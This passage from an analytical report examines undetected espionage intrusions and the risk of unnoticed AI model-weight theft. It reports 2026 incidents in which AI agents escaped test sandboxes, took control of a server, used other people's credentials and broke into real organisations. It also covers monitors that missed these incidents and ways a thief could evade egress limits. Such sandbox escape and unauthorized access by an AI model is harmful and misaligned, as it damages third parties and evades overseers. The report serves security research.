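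If the account is right, the Dutch knew who the intruders were before the group broke into either victim, whereas most attribution starts with an intrusion and works towards a culprit. The Dutch also benefited from their own long stay in Cozy Bear's network, since every month gave them more faces to compare. But they could identify only the group they were watching, so their access would not have exposed Fancy Bear, which was also in one of the victims' networks.

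### How outsiders find victims

Agencies and security firms more often start from a control server than by breaking into an intruder's own offices, which is rare. They may learn the server's address from malware at one victim, or by scanning the internet for machines that respond in the same unusual way as a server they already know. Malware has to contact its server to receive commands, so any other computer that contacts the same address may belong to another victim. Investigators can look for these connections in network operators' traffic records, or get a court order to seize the server and read its contents, as the US government did with Salt Typhoon's server.

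Abandoned servers can also help. If an intruder lets a web address lapse, a security firm can register it and identify victims by seeing which machines still try to connect. Malware that the intruder has forgotten about may keep trying for years after the server that sent its commands is gone.

The investigators then have to work out whose computer it is and persuade the owner to listen. An internet address may identify only a telecoms or cloud company with thousands of customers. The call may reach a help desk, as it did at the DNC, or a manager who takes it for a scam, as in Littleton. Outside parties told the victim about the intrusion in about a third of Mandiant's 2025 cases, but that figure covers only victims who then called in Mandiant. An agency that wants to protect its source may decide not to tell the victim.

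### Is detection a precondition of attribution?

Someone must detect an intrusion before it can be attributed, but it doesn't have to be the victim. The FBI had a name for the DNC's intruder months before the DNC could find any trace of it. If the Dutch did see the attack as it began, the dwell time was close to zero, counting detection by anyone, even though the DNC took months to find the intruder.

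The Dutch case also shows how watching a group in advance can shorten the delay before anyone names an intruder. For the engineering firm, the investigation added 42 days after detection. An agency that is already watching a group has done much of that work before the break-in, so it can detect and attribute the intrusion at almost the same time, and the remaining delay is mostly the time it takes to decide whom to tell. This works only for groups that someone is watching, and outsiders rarely publish how many those are. If nobody is watching the intruder, the victim's own detection and logs may still be the only way to get a name.

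## How many intrusions are never discovered?

Published dwell times leave out every intrusion that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many there are. A simple model shows how large the number could be without changing the published medians. Some direct evidence also comes from break-ins whose intruders left a full record of what they did. Some of these intruders were security testers working with permission, and others were AI models that broke into real organisations by accident in 2026.

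### Intruders who leave before anyone notices

Suppose every intrusion has the same detection hazard $h$, every intruder leaves after $L$ days, and nobody finds anything after that. An intruder gets through one day unnoticed with probability $1-h$, and through $L$ days with probability $(1-h)^L$. When $h$ is small, this is very close to:

$$\text{share never found} = e^{-hL}$$

If the detection hazard $h$ is 0.5% per day and the intruder stays for $L = 90$ days, then $hL = 0.45$, and the chance of escaping detection is $e^{-0.45}$, or about 0.64. Out of 1,000 such intrusions, victims find 362 and never learn of the other 638.

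A responder who investigated all 362 would report their median dwell time, which is the day $m$ by which victims had found half of them:

$$1 - e^{-hm} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-hL}\right)$$

$$m = \frac{1}{h}\ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-hL}} = \frac{1}{0.005}\ln\frac{2}{1.638} \approx 40 \text{ days}$$

The table repeats the calculation for other hazards, keeping the stay at 90 days.

| Chance of detection per day | Share never found | Median dwell time of those found |
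|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 44 days |
| 0.5% | 64% | 40 days |
| 1% | 41% | 35 days |
| 2% | 17% | 27 days |
| 5% | 1% | 14 days |

Doubling the hazard from 0.5% to 1% would be a big improvement in security. It leads to the discovery of another 231 of the 1,000 intrusions, yet the median falls by only five days. When the hazard is low, discoveries are spread almost evenly over the 90 days, so their median is close to 45 days however few there are, and it mostly reflects how long intruders stay.

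The median dwell time of discovered intrusions can therefore fall while the share never discovered rises. If the chance of detection stays at 0.5% a day but intruders leave after 30 days instead of 90, the median drops from 40 days to 14, and the share never discovered rises from 64% to 86%.

The share of intrusions never found depends only on $hL$, the daily risk of discovery multiplied by the length of the stay, so spies who stay longer lose some of the safety they gain by being quiet. A spy who runs a tenth of the daily risk but stays ten times as long, 900 days instead of 90, has the same 64% chance of escaping discovery.

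### More realistic assumptions

Real intruders don't all leave on the same day. Suppose instead that each has a constant chance $\mu$ per day of leaving. Detection and departure then compete to end the intrusion, and for small daily chances:

$$\text{share never found} = \frac{\mu}{h+\mu} \qquad\qquad m = \frac{\ln 2}{h+\mu}$$

The median dwell time depends only on the sum of two daily chances, that the spy leaves and that the spy trips an alarm. For Mandiant's espionage cases, with a median of 122 days, the sum would be about 0.57% per day. The share of intrusions that victims discover depends on how that sum is divided. Victims eventually find all the spies if spies never leave, half if a spy is as likely to leave as to trip an alarm on any given day, and a tenth if leaving is nine times as likely.

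A responder couldn't tell the three cases apart even from a complete list of recorded dwell times, because the list would look the same in each. Statisticians call this a competing risks problem. They usually deal with it by also counting the intruders who leave before anyone detects them, but that is impossible when the intruders were never noticed.

Intrusions can also be discovered after the intruder has left. In the earlier example, with a 90-day stay and a 0.5% daily hazard, 64% of intrusions are never found and the median time to discovery is 40 days. If there were also a 0.1% chance per day, for a year after the intruder leaves, that someone finds old traces or the stolen files, the share never found would fall to 44% and the median would rise to 65 days. Victims would be discovering more intrusions, but anyone who saw only the median would think they had become worse at detection.

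The hazard probably isn't constant either. Intruders are often easiest to detect at the start, when they are exploring the network. Suppose the hazard is 5% per day for the first five days and 0.1% from then until the intruder leaves on day 90. The median dwell time among the intrusions found is then three days, as in Sophos's latest cases, and 72% of all intrusions are never found. A three-day median is therefore compatible with missing most of the intruders who don't reveal themselves. The 72% isn't an estimate for Sophos's clients, since many of their intruders are ransomware gangs, which eventually do reveal themselves.

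Victims also differ in how likely they are to detect an intruder. Suppose half of all organisations have a daily detection hazard of 2% and the other half 0.1%, and intruders stay 90 days in each. The median dwell time among the intrusions found is 28 days, and 54% of all intrusions remain undiscovered. About 91% of the known cases come from the well-monitored half, even though intruders broke into the other half just as often. Responders would therefore learn very little about intrusions at poorly monitored organisations.

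### Estimating the missing cases

No study seems to have measured what share of espionage intrusions go undiscovered. But researchers in other fields have faced similar problems, and their methods show what an estimate would require.

Dwell-time data cover only intrusions that have been discovered, so they can't show how many stay hidden for longer than the longest period in the data, or are never found. Epidemiologists had the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to work out how long HIV takes to cause AIDS by studying patients infected through blood transfusions. Their records covered only people who had already fallen ill, so the slowest cases were missing. Statistical methods can partly correct for this when researchers know how long each person could have been under observation, but they can't show how many infected people would fall ill after the longest period in the data, or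 never.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method could estimate the number of intrusions from two lists of victims. Suppose companies discover 40 intrusions themselves, an intelligence agency separately learns of 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The agency has found 30% of the intrusions the companies discovered. If it has also found 30% of all intrusions, there are 100 in total. The two lists together contain 58, which leaves 42 undiscovered.

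This method undercounts intrusions if some intruders are easy and others hard for everyone to find. Suppose 50 of the 100 intruders are careless and 50 are so careful that nobody sees them. The companies and the agency each find 60% of the careless ones, so each list has 30 intrusions, with 18 in common. The estimate is then 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, which leaves out every careful intruder.

The lists aren't independent in practice either. Once an agency warns a victim, the victim can no longer discover the intrusion on its own. The FBI's list of about 200 Volt Typhoon victims could still be useful if the FBI published how many of them, unlike the utility in Littleton, had noticed the intrusion before it called.

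### Authorised tests

In an authorised test, the testers know they broke in even if no one else notices, so undetected intrusions can be counted. In early 2023, CISA ran a test called SILENTSHIELD against a US federal agency without warning the staff who defended its network. The testers imitated a state intruder, and one of their aims was to measure how long they could stay. According to CISA's July 2024 account, they went unnoticed for about five months, until CISA told the defenders.

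The agency had a good chance to find the testers much earlier. Soon after getting in, they told their contacts at the agency that one of its servers lacked a security update. The agency took more than two weeks to install it and didn't examine the affected servers closely enough to see that someone had already used the flaw.

Five months is a minimum, because the testers chose when to stop. It is also a single result. If the agency had a 2% chance per day of detecting the testers, they would still have gone undetected for 150 days about 5% of the time. The test is therefore strong evidence only against daily detection chances above about 2%, which correspond to median dwell times of less than about five weeks.

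Other CISA tests had broadly similar results. In 2022, a large critical infrastructure organisation failed to detect CISA's testers throughout the exercise, even when the testers tried to provoke a response. In a test that CISA described in November 2024, another infrastructure organisation found evidence of the testers' early activity but failed to act on it promptly. The testers had got in through a backdoor left behind by an earlier security assessment.

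These tests probably make defenders look worse than they are on average, because CISA publishes tests from which others can learn, and they would learn less from one in which the defenders caught everyone on the second day. But a real state group can spend more time and money than CISA's testers, and doesn't have to follow rules about what it may touch.

### AI models that broke into real organisations

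AI companies test their models' hacking ability with exercises against made-up companies. In several tests in 2026, the models had internet access by mistake and broke into real organisations. The AI companies keep transcripts of what their models do, so they could search for intrusions that no victim had reported.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models, which the company began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs and three organisations. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unrecognised for between 85 and 114 days.

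Anthropic tried to notify all three organisations on 27 July. By 30 July, when it published its findings, it had reached two, and neither had detected anything. It could hardly have known whether the third, which it was still trying to reach, had detected the activity. Yet later in the same post, Anthropic says that the affected organisations had not, without limiting the claim to the two it had reached. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* also reports the broader claim.

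One of the three was a security company. Claude had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, which automatically removed it after about an hour, but the company's scanner had already run it. The removal stopped the package from spreading but did not alert the company to the intrusion. The Record notes that Anthropic did not say whether Claude had encountered a decoy, which security firms sometimes set up to attract attackers. If it had, the company's failure to respond would be little evidence of how well it protects its real systems.

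Anthropic's first search also missed an incident, finding only three of four even though the company had the intruder's own records. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, Anthropic came across a set that the search had overlooked. The set contained the fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unrecognised for six to eight months. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

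*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, the firm that built the tests, explains why the incidents were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the firm's advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. The logs were already full of attacks because the simulations called for them, so monitoring software that flags hacking would have flagged nearly everything. Detection is easier, at least in principle, for a company whose computers aren't supposed to attack anyone.

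The fact that two victims noticed nothing is weak evidence about how often spies who stay for months are detected. Each of Claude's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, only part of it inside a real organisation. If an intruder has a 0.5% chance of being detected each day, one who leaves after 34 hours has a 99% chance of going unnoticed during that time. To have even odds of catching that intruder, a victim would need about a 39% chance of detection per day. The two cases are somewhat better evidence that victims seldom discover a short intrusion afterwards, since these victims had up to three months to find traces of it.

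Anthropic also found that Claude did not try to conceal evidence of its actions in any of the four incidents. A spy who covered their traces would presumably have been even harder to find. However, Irregular designed one of the exercises so that models had to try to avoid detection, so a model may have worked more quietly than a careless intruder would. But Claude was not always discreet, since it deleted some of the victim's records in one incident.

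### Meta's and Google's models

Meta and Google have disclosed less about discovery. In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, according to Gold in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. In its statement to her, Meta did not say whether the other company had noticed the intrusion.

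Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the AI companies concerned in late July, roughly two to three months later. Google didn't disclose the incidents then, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Google confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. It said it had contacted the affected companies, but didn't say whether any of them already knew about the intrusions.

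Adding up the victims of the different models would probably count some of them more than once. Irregular had accidentally given a made-up company the name of a real internet domain, and models from several of its customers targeted that domain. If they all reached the same organisation, one victim may have missed several intrusions. But this would be evidence about only one victim, and not a typical one, since Irregular says the domain lacked several common security measures and was easy for most leading models to break into.

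### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, noticed an intrusion within days. The intruders were AI agents, models that work through tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing them, and they had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The dates of the agents' first and last actions come from Hugging Face's own timeline, as described in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

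| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first stray file to a shared internal server | |
| 12 May | Agents start leaving each other messages on the server | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; an internal team sees some of this activity around the same time | Agents write to the site using other people's accounts |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board; they let the test continue | |
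| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the server, and shut it down | |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | |
| 9 July | | First recorded action of the intrusion |
| 11 July | | First confirmed access to internal data |
| 13 July | | Last recorded action, after the security team cuts off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown |
| 19 July | Another alert starts a new investigation | |
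| 20 July | OpenAI recognises its own agents | Hugging Face learns who the intruder was |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |

The intrusion at Hugging Face had a dwell time of at most four and a half days, counted from the first recorded action, or less than two and a half, counted from the first confirmed access to internal data. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it used AI to sort through its security data, and that a combination of the signals the AI picked out exposed the intrusion. Much of the activity took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert for this intrusion may not have done so.

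The intruders also gave Hugging Face far more to notice than Claude gave most of its victims. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events as the agents moved through several of its internal systems. This difference in visible activity partly explains the contrast with Anthropic's cases, so the contrast doesn't show how much Hugging Face's monitoring contributed.

On 16 July, Hugging Face had detected the attack and knew that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model they used or who was running them. OpenAI didn't know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already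 cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and that OpenAI then realised it was the source.

According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's own investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers and an outside account that the agents used for storage. Neither was enough by itself for Hugging Face to name the intruder publicly. Attribution took about a week after detection, and it might have taken much longer if OpenAI hadn't been looking into its own alert. An intruder who wanted to stay anonymous would not have called Hugging Face, as OpenAI did.

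### How long OpenAI failed to recognise the activity

OpenAI took much longer than Hugging Face to understand what its agents were doing, though the exact time depends on what counts as recognition. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The alert on 27 June came 32 days after the agents first got online through the server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the alert to agents using the board to move through the network, but decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after 40 days, responders found that the agents had taken over the server. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with a break-in at another company until 20 July, after 55 days.

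By the strict definition of detection, OpenAI probably detected the intrusion into its own server on 5 July, nine days after the agents gained administrator control there on 26 June. But people had seen important parts of the wider incident weeks earlier. OpenAI says that even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board or why it mattered. The Justice Department had the same problem with its Orion server.

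The agents also accessed Hugging Face's site on 13 and 26 May, using exposed login tokens belonging to other users. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, so it doesn't lengthen that dwell time. Hugging Face didn't mention the May activity in its July disclosure. It detected the large July intrusion within days, but may well have overlooked the smaller misuse of its users' accounts two months earlier, which would have looked much like ordinary customer activity.

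Outsiders have examined only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of who noticed what in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself, though it is unflattering enough to be credible.

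OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic got less reassuring results from a similar check of its own incidents. One type of monitor missed the case involving the security company because it classified the whole incident as a simulation, based on Claude's written reasoning. Both companies tested monitors on incidents they already understood, which is easier than catching a new one.

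### From individual cases to a rate

Of the five organisations in these tests and accidents for which the outcome is reasonably clear, only Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. The other four are the agency in SILENTSHIELD, the organisation CISA tested in 2022, and the two that Anthropic reached in July. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would run from under 1% to about 72%.

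The discovered intrusions aren't a random sample. The intruders stayed for between a few hours and five months, and the victims ranged from a federal agency to a website with poor security. Hugging Face would have been in the news even if OpenAI had never checked its records, but nobody would have heard of Anthropic's victims without a search. The AI companies also found their incidents close together. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and Irregular alerted its other customers within days. Otherwise, incidents from January, April and May might have stayed unknown for much longer, or permanently.

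None of the intruders was a state. A state group would probably hide its traces better than Claude did, which would lower the daily chance of detection, but it would also tend to stay longer, giving the victim more days to notice. Which effect is larger depends on $h$ and $L$, and outsiders know neither for spies who were never caught. What the Dutch saw inside Cozy Bear's network may be the closest thing to a state intruder's own records, but they have not published any count of the group's victims who never noticed.

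## Could a theft of model weights go unnoticed?

Someone who steals model weights needs only one complete copy and can leave as soon as it has arrived, whereas a spy who reads a ministry's email has to stay to keep learning. Like most victims, an AI developer that discovers an intrusion late can still throw the intruder out, change the passwords and limit further losses, but it can't get the copy back or stop it from working. So the most important question is whether the developer notices before the copying ends, and the next is whether it would ever find out afterwards.

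### Why nobody might notice

Stealing model weights doesn't break anything, and a state that wants the model for its own use has no reason to announce the theft. Dave Banerjee, in a short online post on why attackers might want frontier weights, argues that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model because it has too few chips and too small a business to match OpenAI's prices. It would do better to use the model on its own machines for purposes such as hacking or research, where no customer could recognise it.

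Microsoft learned that Storm-0558 had its signing key only because the group used the key against a customer that was monitoring for intrusions. A government that runs a stolen model in its own data centre gives outsiders no such chance to detect the theft. FireEye, itself a victim of the SolarWinds compromise, alerted the others, but there are only a handful of frontier developers to steal from, so a model theft may have no other victim to report it.

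### Why somebody might

Weights are large files that a developer can keep in a few places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, contrasts them with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Although a company can't log every conversation, it can log every time a person or program opens the weights and ask about any access it didn't expect.

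The traffic should be conspicuous too. Inference servers run a finished model to answer users' requests. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that these servers do a single, predictable job, which makes odd traffic easier to spot than on an office network. A terabyte going to an unfamiliar address should stand out. But the paper also notes that the load on these servers varies a great deal, so a thief could hide the transfer in the normal variation.

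A theft could go unnoticed for other reasons. A developer has to copy its weights to every data centre that serves the model, and these legitimate transfers make other large transfers look more normal. A terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive, and network monitoring won't detect someone carrying it out of the building. Even when there are alerts, staff have to understand them. OpenAI had alerts about its own agents in 2026 but still took weeks to recognise what the agents were doing.

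### How long the copying takes

Developers of closed models rarely publish their size. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters, as the individual learned numbers are called. At one byte each they fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, which is a convenient size for an example. (Brown and colleagues assume 3.6 terabytes for a model like GPT-4.) The time to copy it is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

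$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{8}\ \text{bits per second}} = 80{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 22\ \text{hours}$$

At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary speed for a home connection, a one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to transfer. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 93 days, which is still shorter than the 122-day median dwell time for espionage in Mandiant's 2025 cases. More than half of those spies therefore stayed hidden long enough to finish the transfer even at the slower speed.

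To estimate the odds roughly, suppose the developer has the same chance of detecting the thief every day. The table uses a daily chance of 0.57%, which matches Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage, and one of 5%, which represents a company that watches its weights much more closely.

| Speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Chance of finishing undetected at 0.57% a day | Chance of finishing undetected at 5% a day |
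|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 99% | 95% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 95% | 62% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 59% | 1% |

Good monitoring and slow connections are very effective together. Monitoring alone makes little difference if the thief can copy the weights in a day, and slow connections alone help only moderately if hardly anyone is watching. The odds cover only the copying. The thief must first get in and find the files, which adds days on which the intrusion could be detected.

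Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could compress the weights 16 to 100 times, which would cut the time needed to get them out from months to days. At 1 megabit per second, 16-fold compression reduces the transfer from 93 days to just under six. If the developer has a 5% chance of detecting the theft each day, this raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 1% to 74%. With 100-fold compression, the transfer takes 22 hours.

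The upper end of that range is much less certain than the lower. The 16-fold figure comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which lost only 1.6 percentage points on a standard test of knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test when compressed about tenfold, although the researchers put far less work into restoring it. They infer the highest ratios from how closely the compressed numbers match the originals in a still larger model, but they did not test how well that model performs after compression. A thief might accept some damage, since a slightly worse copy of a frontier model is still worth having.

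The table also treats the daily risk as the same at every speed, and Brown and colleagues make the same simplification. In practice a faster transfer is easier to see. Suppose the daily risk rises in proportion to the speed $s$, so that it equals $ks$ for some constant $k$. Copying a file of size $M$ takes $M/s$ days, and the chance of finishing undetected is:

$$e^{-ks \times M/s} = e^{-kM}$$

If the risk of detection each day is proportional to the amount of data moved that day, the thief's speed doesn't affect the total risk. A thief who goes ten times slower runs a tenth of the daily risk for ten times as long, and can improve the odds only by making the file smaller. Going slowly does help against an alarm that goes off above a fixed volume, because the thief can stay below it. If most of the risk comes from simply being in the network, it is better to hurry.

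### Limits on outbound traffic

A developer can slow a thief down by limiting how much data may leave the servers that hold the weights. Brown and colleagues describe such limits as one of the simplest and most effective defences. But the limit must be high enough to serve customers, who need a lot of data if the service is popular.

Brown and colleagues suppose that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. For 100 million users, that is 3 terabytes a day, an average of about 280 megabits per second. If outgoing data were limited to that amount, a thief who could use 1% of the limit would need 33 days to steal a terabyte. If each user also receives one image a day, the limit has to be about 50 times higher, and a thief using 1% of it would need less than a day. They therefore suggest separating the servers that run the language model from those that send finished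 images, audio and text to users, so that the limit on the first group can stay close to what text requires.

The limit is much stronger if it applies to each machine. If the service runs on 10,000 servers that share the text traffic equally, each one needs only about 28,000 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte would take nine years to send, or about seven months after 16-fold compression. The thief would have to control many servers at once or find a place without a limit, such as a backup, a research cluster or a partner's data centre.

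Monitoring who opens the weight files covers some of those places, and it can catch an insider copying them to a portable drive, which a limit on network traffic would miss. It works best when few people need to open the files. If hundreds of researchers load the weights every week, another load by an authorized account looks like routine work, much as a North Korean IT worker's login does.

### RAND's security levels and the developers

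RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) proposes five security levels, each designed to resist a more capable class of attacker than the last. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs and other groups without state backing, while levels 4 and 5 are meant for state-backed attackers. The levels don't indicate how long a company would take to notice an attacker who got through.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that put both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection carries some weight for detection in particular, because outsiders can see very little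 of how a company monitors its own files.

According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats sophisticated insiders, and state attackers that use chains of new zero-days, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. Anthropic said that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against these attackers, and that it was investing heavily to reach that standard. It therefore doesn't currently undertake to stop the attackers most likely to want to copy the weights unnoticed. The reported assessments don't cover Google.

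Both assessed companies evidently take the threat seriously, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they have been hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies. People with that background may help most with insiders. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated spying through people, and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. They were assessing the theft of techniques, but a recruited employee with access to the weights could steal those too.

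### Imitation through a public interface

Much of the recent news about China "stealing" American AI concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model to reproduce another's behaviour. Just Security, a law and policy forum, describes distillation as an established and often legitimate technique. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were distilling US frontier models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The warning named six firms and covered Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Anthropic said seven China-based labs had used fake accounts and networks of proxies to distil Claude (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

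Someone can imitate a model without copying its weights, by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. The imitation is usually noticeably weaker than the original. A thief who has the weights has the original itself and can try to remove its safeguards.

A developer is more likely to notice distillation than a theft of weights. Distillation runs through the developer's own service, so the developer has a record of the accounts and the questions, even if it takes months to see the pattern. Once stolen weights are on someone else's machines, the developer receives no data about how they are used. Anthropic identified seven distillation campaigns, but that is hardly any evidence that it would have caught a theft of weights.

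### Linwei Ding at Google

The closest well-documented precedent is the theft of AI secrets by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who had permission to see confidential designs for the chips and software in its AI data centres. The following account comes from the indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal account |
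| 2 May 2023 | Last upload in this series, by now more than 500 files |
| 24 November 2023 | Ding pitches his own startup to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | Ding uploads more files, to another personal account |
| 8 December 2023 | Google, having detected the December upload, questions him; he signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 26 December 2023 | Ding resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the pitch in Beijing, searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads |

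The first series of uploads went undiscovered for 587 days, while Google's monitoring caught the December upload within six days. Ding had pasted the contents of the earlier files into a notes application and saved them as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The US Department of Justice later put the total at more than 1,000 files.

Google's logs had recorded the uploads, but nobody had noticed them. Three weeks after Ding assured an investigator that he had no plans to leave, Google heard about the startup, and only then did it search far enough back to find them. If he had stayed away from investor conferences or waited until the logs expired, Google might never have found out. Ding was not an expert spy. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

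Model weights would be harder to steal unnoticed than the documents Ding took. A terabyte is harder to get past a monitor than five hundred documents, and far fewer people need to copy a model than need to read design documents. But Ding was careless about what he did afterwards, whereas a state's agent would presumably have been told to keep quiet.

Investigators knew who had taken the files but had trouble proving for whom. A jury convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports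 that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

### OpenAI's forum and Mistral's leaked model

Hackers got into an internal forum at OpenAI in 2023 and took details of the company's technology from employees' posts. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that they didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. Fortune (2024) adds that OpenAI didn't think the hacker had ties to a foreign government and didn't alert the FBI.

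The public learned of the breach in July 2024, about 15 months later, when The New York Times reported it. How OpenAI noticed doesn't seem to be public. The delay between the company's discovery and the public's has no bearing on how well OpenAI detects intruders, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to judge from news reports how often AI companies lose secrets. (In September 2026, a security firm's authorised testers reached OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).)

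Mistral model weights leaked in 2024. The Decoder reports that someone posted a model called Miqu on the message board 4chan, where it drew attention because it did so well in users' tests. Users began to suspect it was Mistral's. According to VentureBeat, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model.

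The leak required no break-in because the customer already had the file. It came to light because the employee released the weights publicly. If the employee had kept them, or passed them quietly to a government, users would have had nothing to test. A developer that gives weights to customers or hosting companies also depends on their monitoring, which may be worse than its own.

Two cases from 2026 involve outside companies of this kind, although neither is a theft of weights. A group of outsiders reportedly used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model from the day of its release, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier (Fortune, 2026). In the other case, attackers stole prompts, the text that users send to a model, from three companies that host AI models, and continued for months before researchers caught it (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter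 Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026). Prompts are tiny compared with weights, so this case is weak evidence about whether a terabyte could be copied out the same way. But the intruders did copy data from AI infrastructure without breaking anything, and they went unnoticed for about as long as a typical espionage intrusion.

### No confirmed theft so far

As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen a frontier model's weights. Recent coverage, such as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on the security assessments, still treats such a theft as a possibility.

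How much comfort to take from that depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Someone must detect it, understand that the weights were the target, and then say so. Suppose that before looking at the news you thought there was a 20% chance that a theft had occurred. Suppose also that a developer would detect 40% of such thefts, and that half of those would become public. The chance that any given theft stays out of the news is then 80%, and hearing of none should lower your estimate only to:

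$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 17\%$$

If 90% of thefts became public, the same lack of public reports would lower the estimate to about 2%. These inputs are invented and the true values are unknown, but the lower publicity rate seems to fit past cases better. For example, OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about the forum breach. A company that has lost its most valuable asset has strong commercial reasons to disclose as little as the law allows, and an intelligence agency that learned of the theft from a secret source may be even less willing to disclose it.

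The delay before discovery weakens the evidence further. Even if thieves of weights were as easy to find as the spies in Mandiant's cases, half of the thefts would go undiscovered for more than 122 days. A theft in the autumn of 2026 would probably still be undiscovered in December.

None of this makes a theft likely. The weights of a closely guarded model may be hard to steal, and states may have found it easier to distil models or recruit engineers. That would explain the lack of a confirmed case just as well as an undetected theft would.

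### What could reveal a theft later

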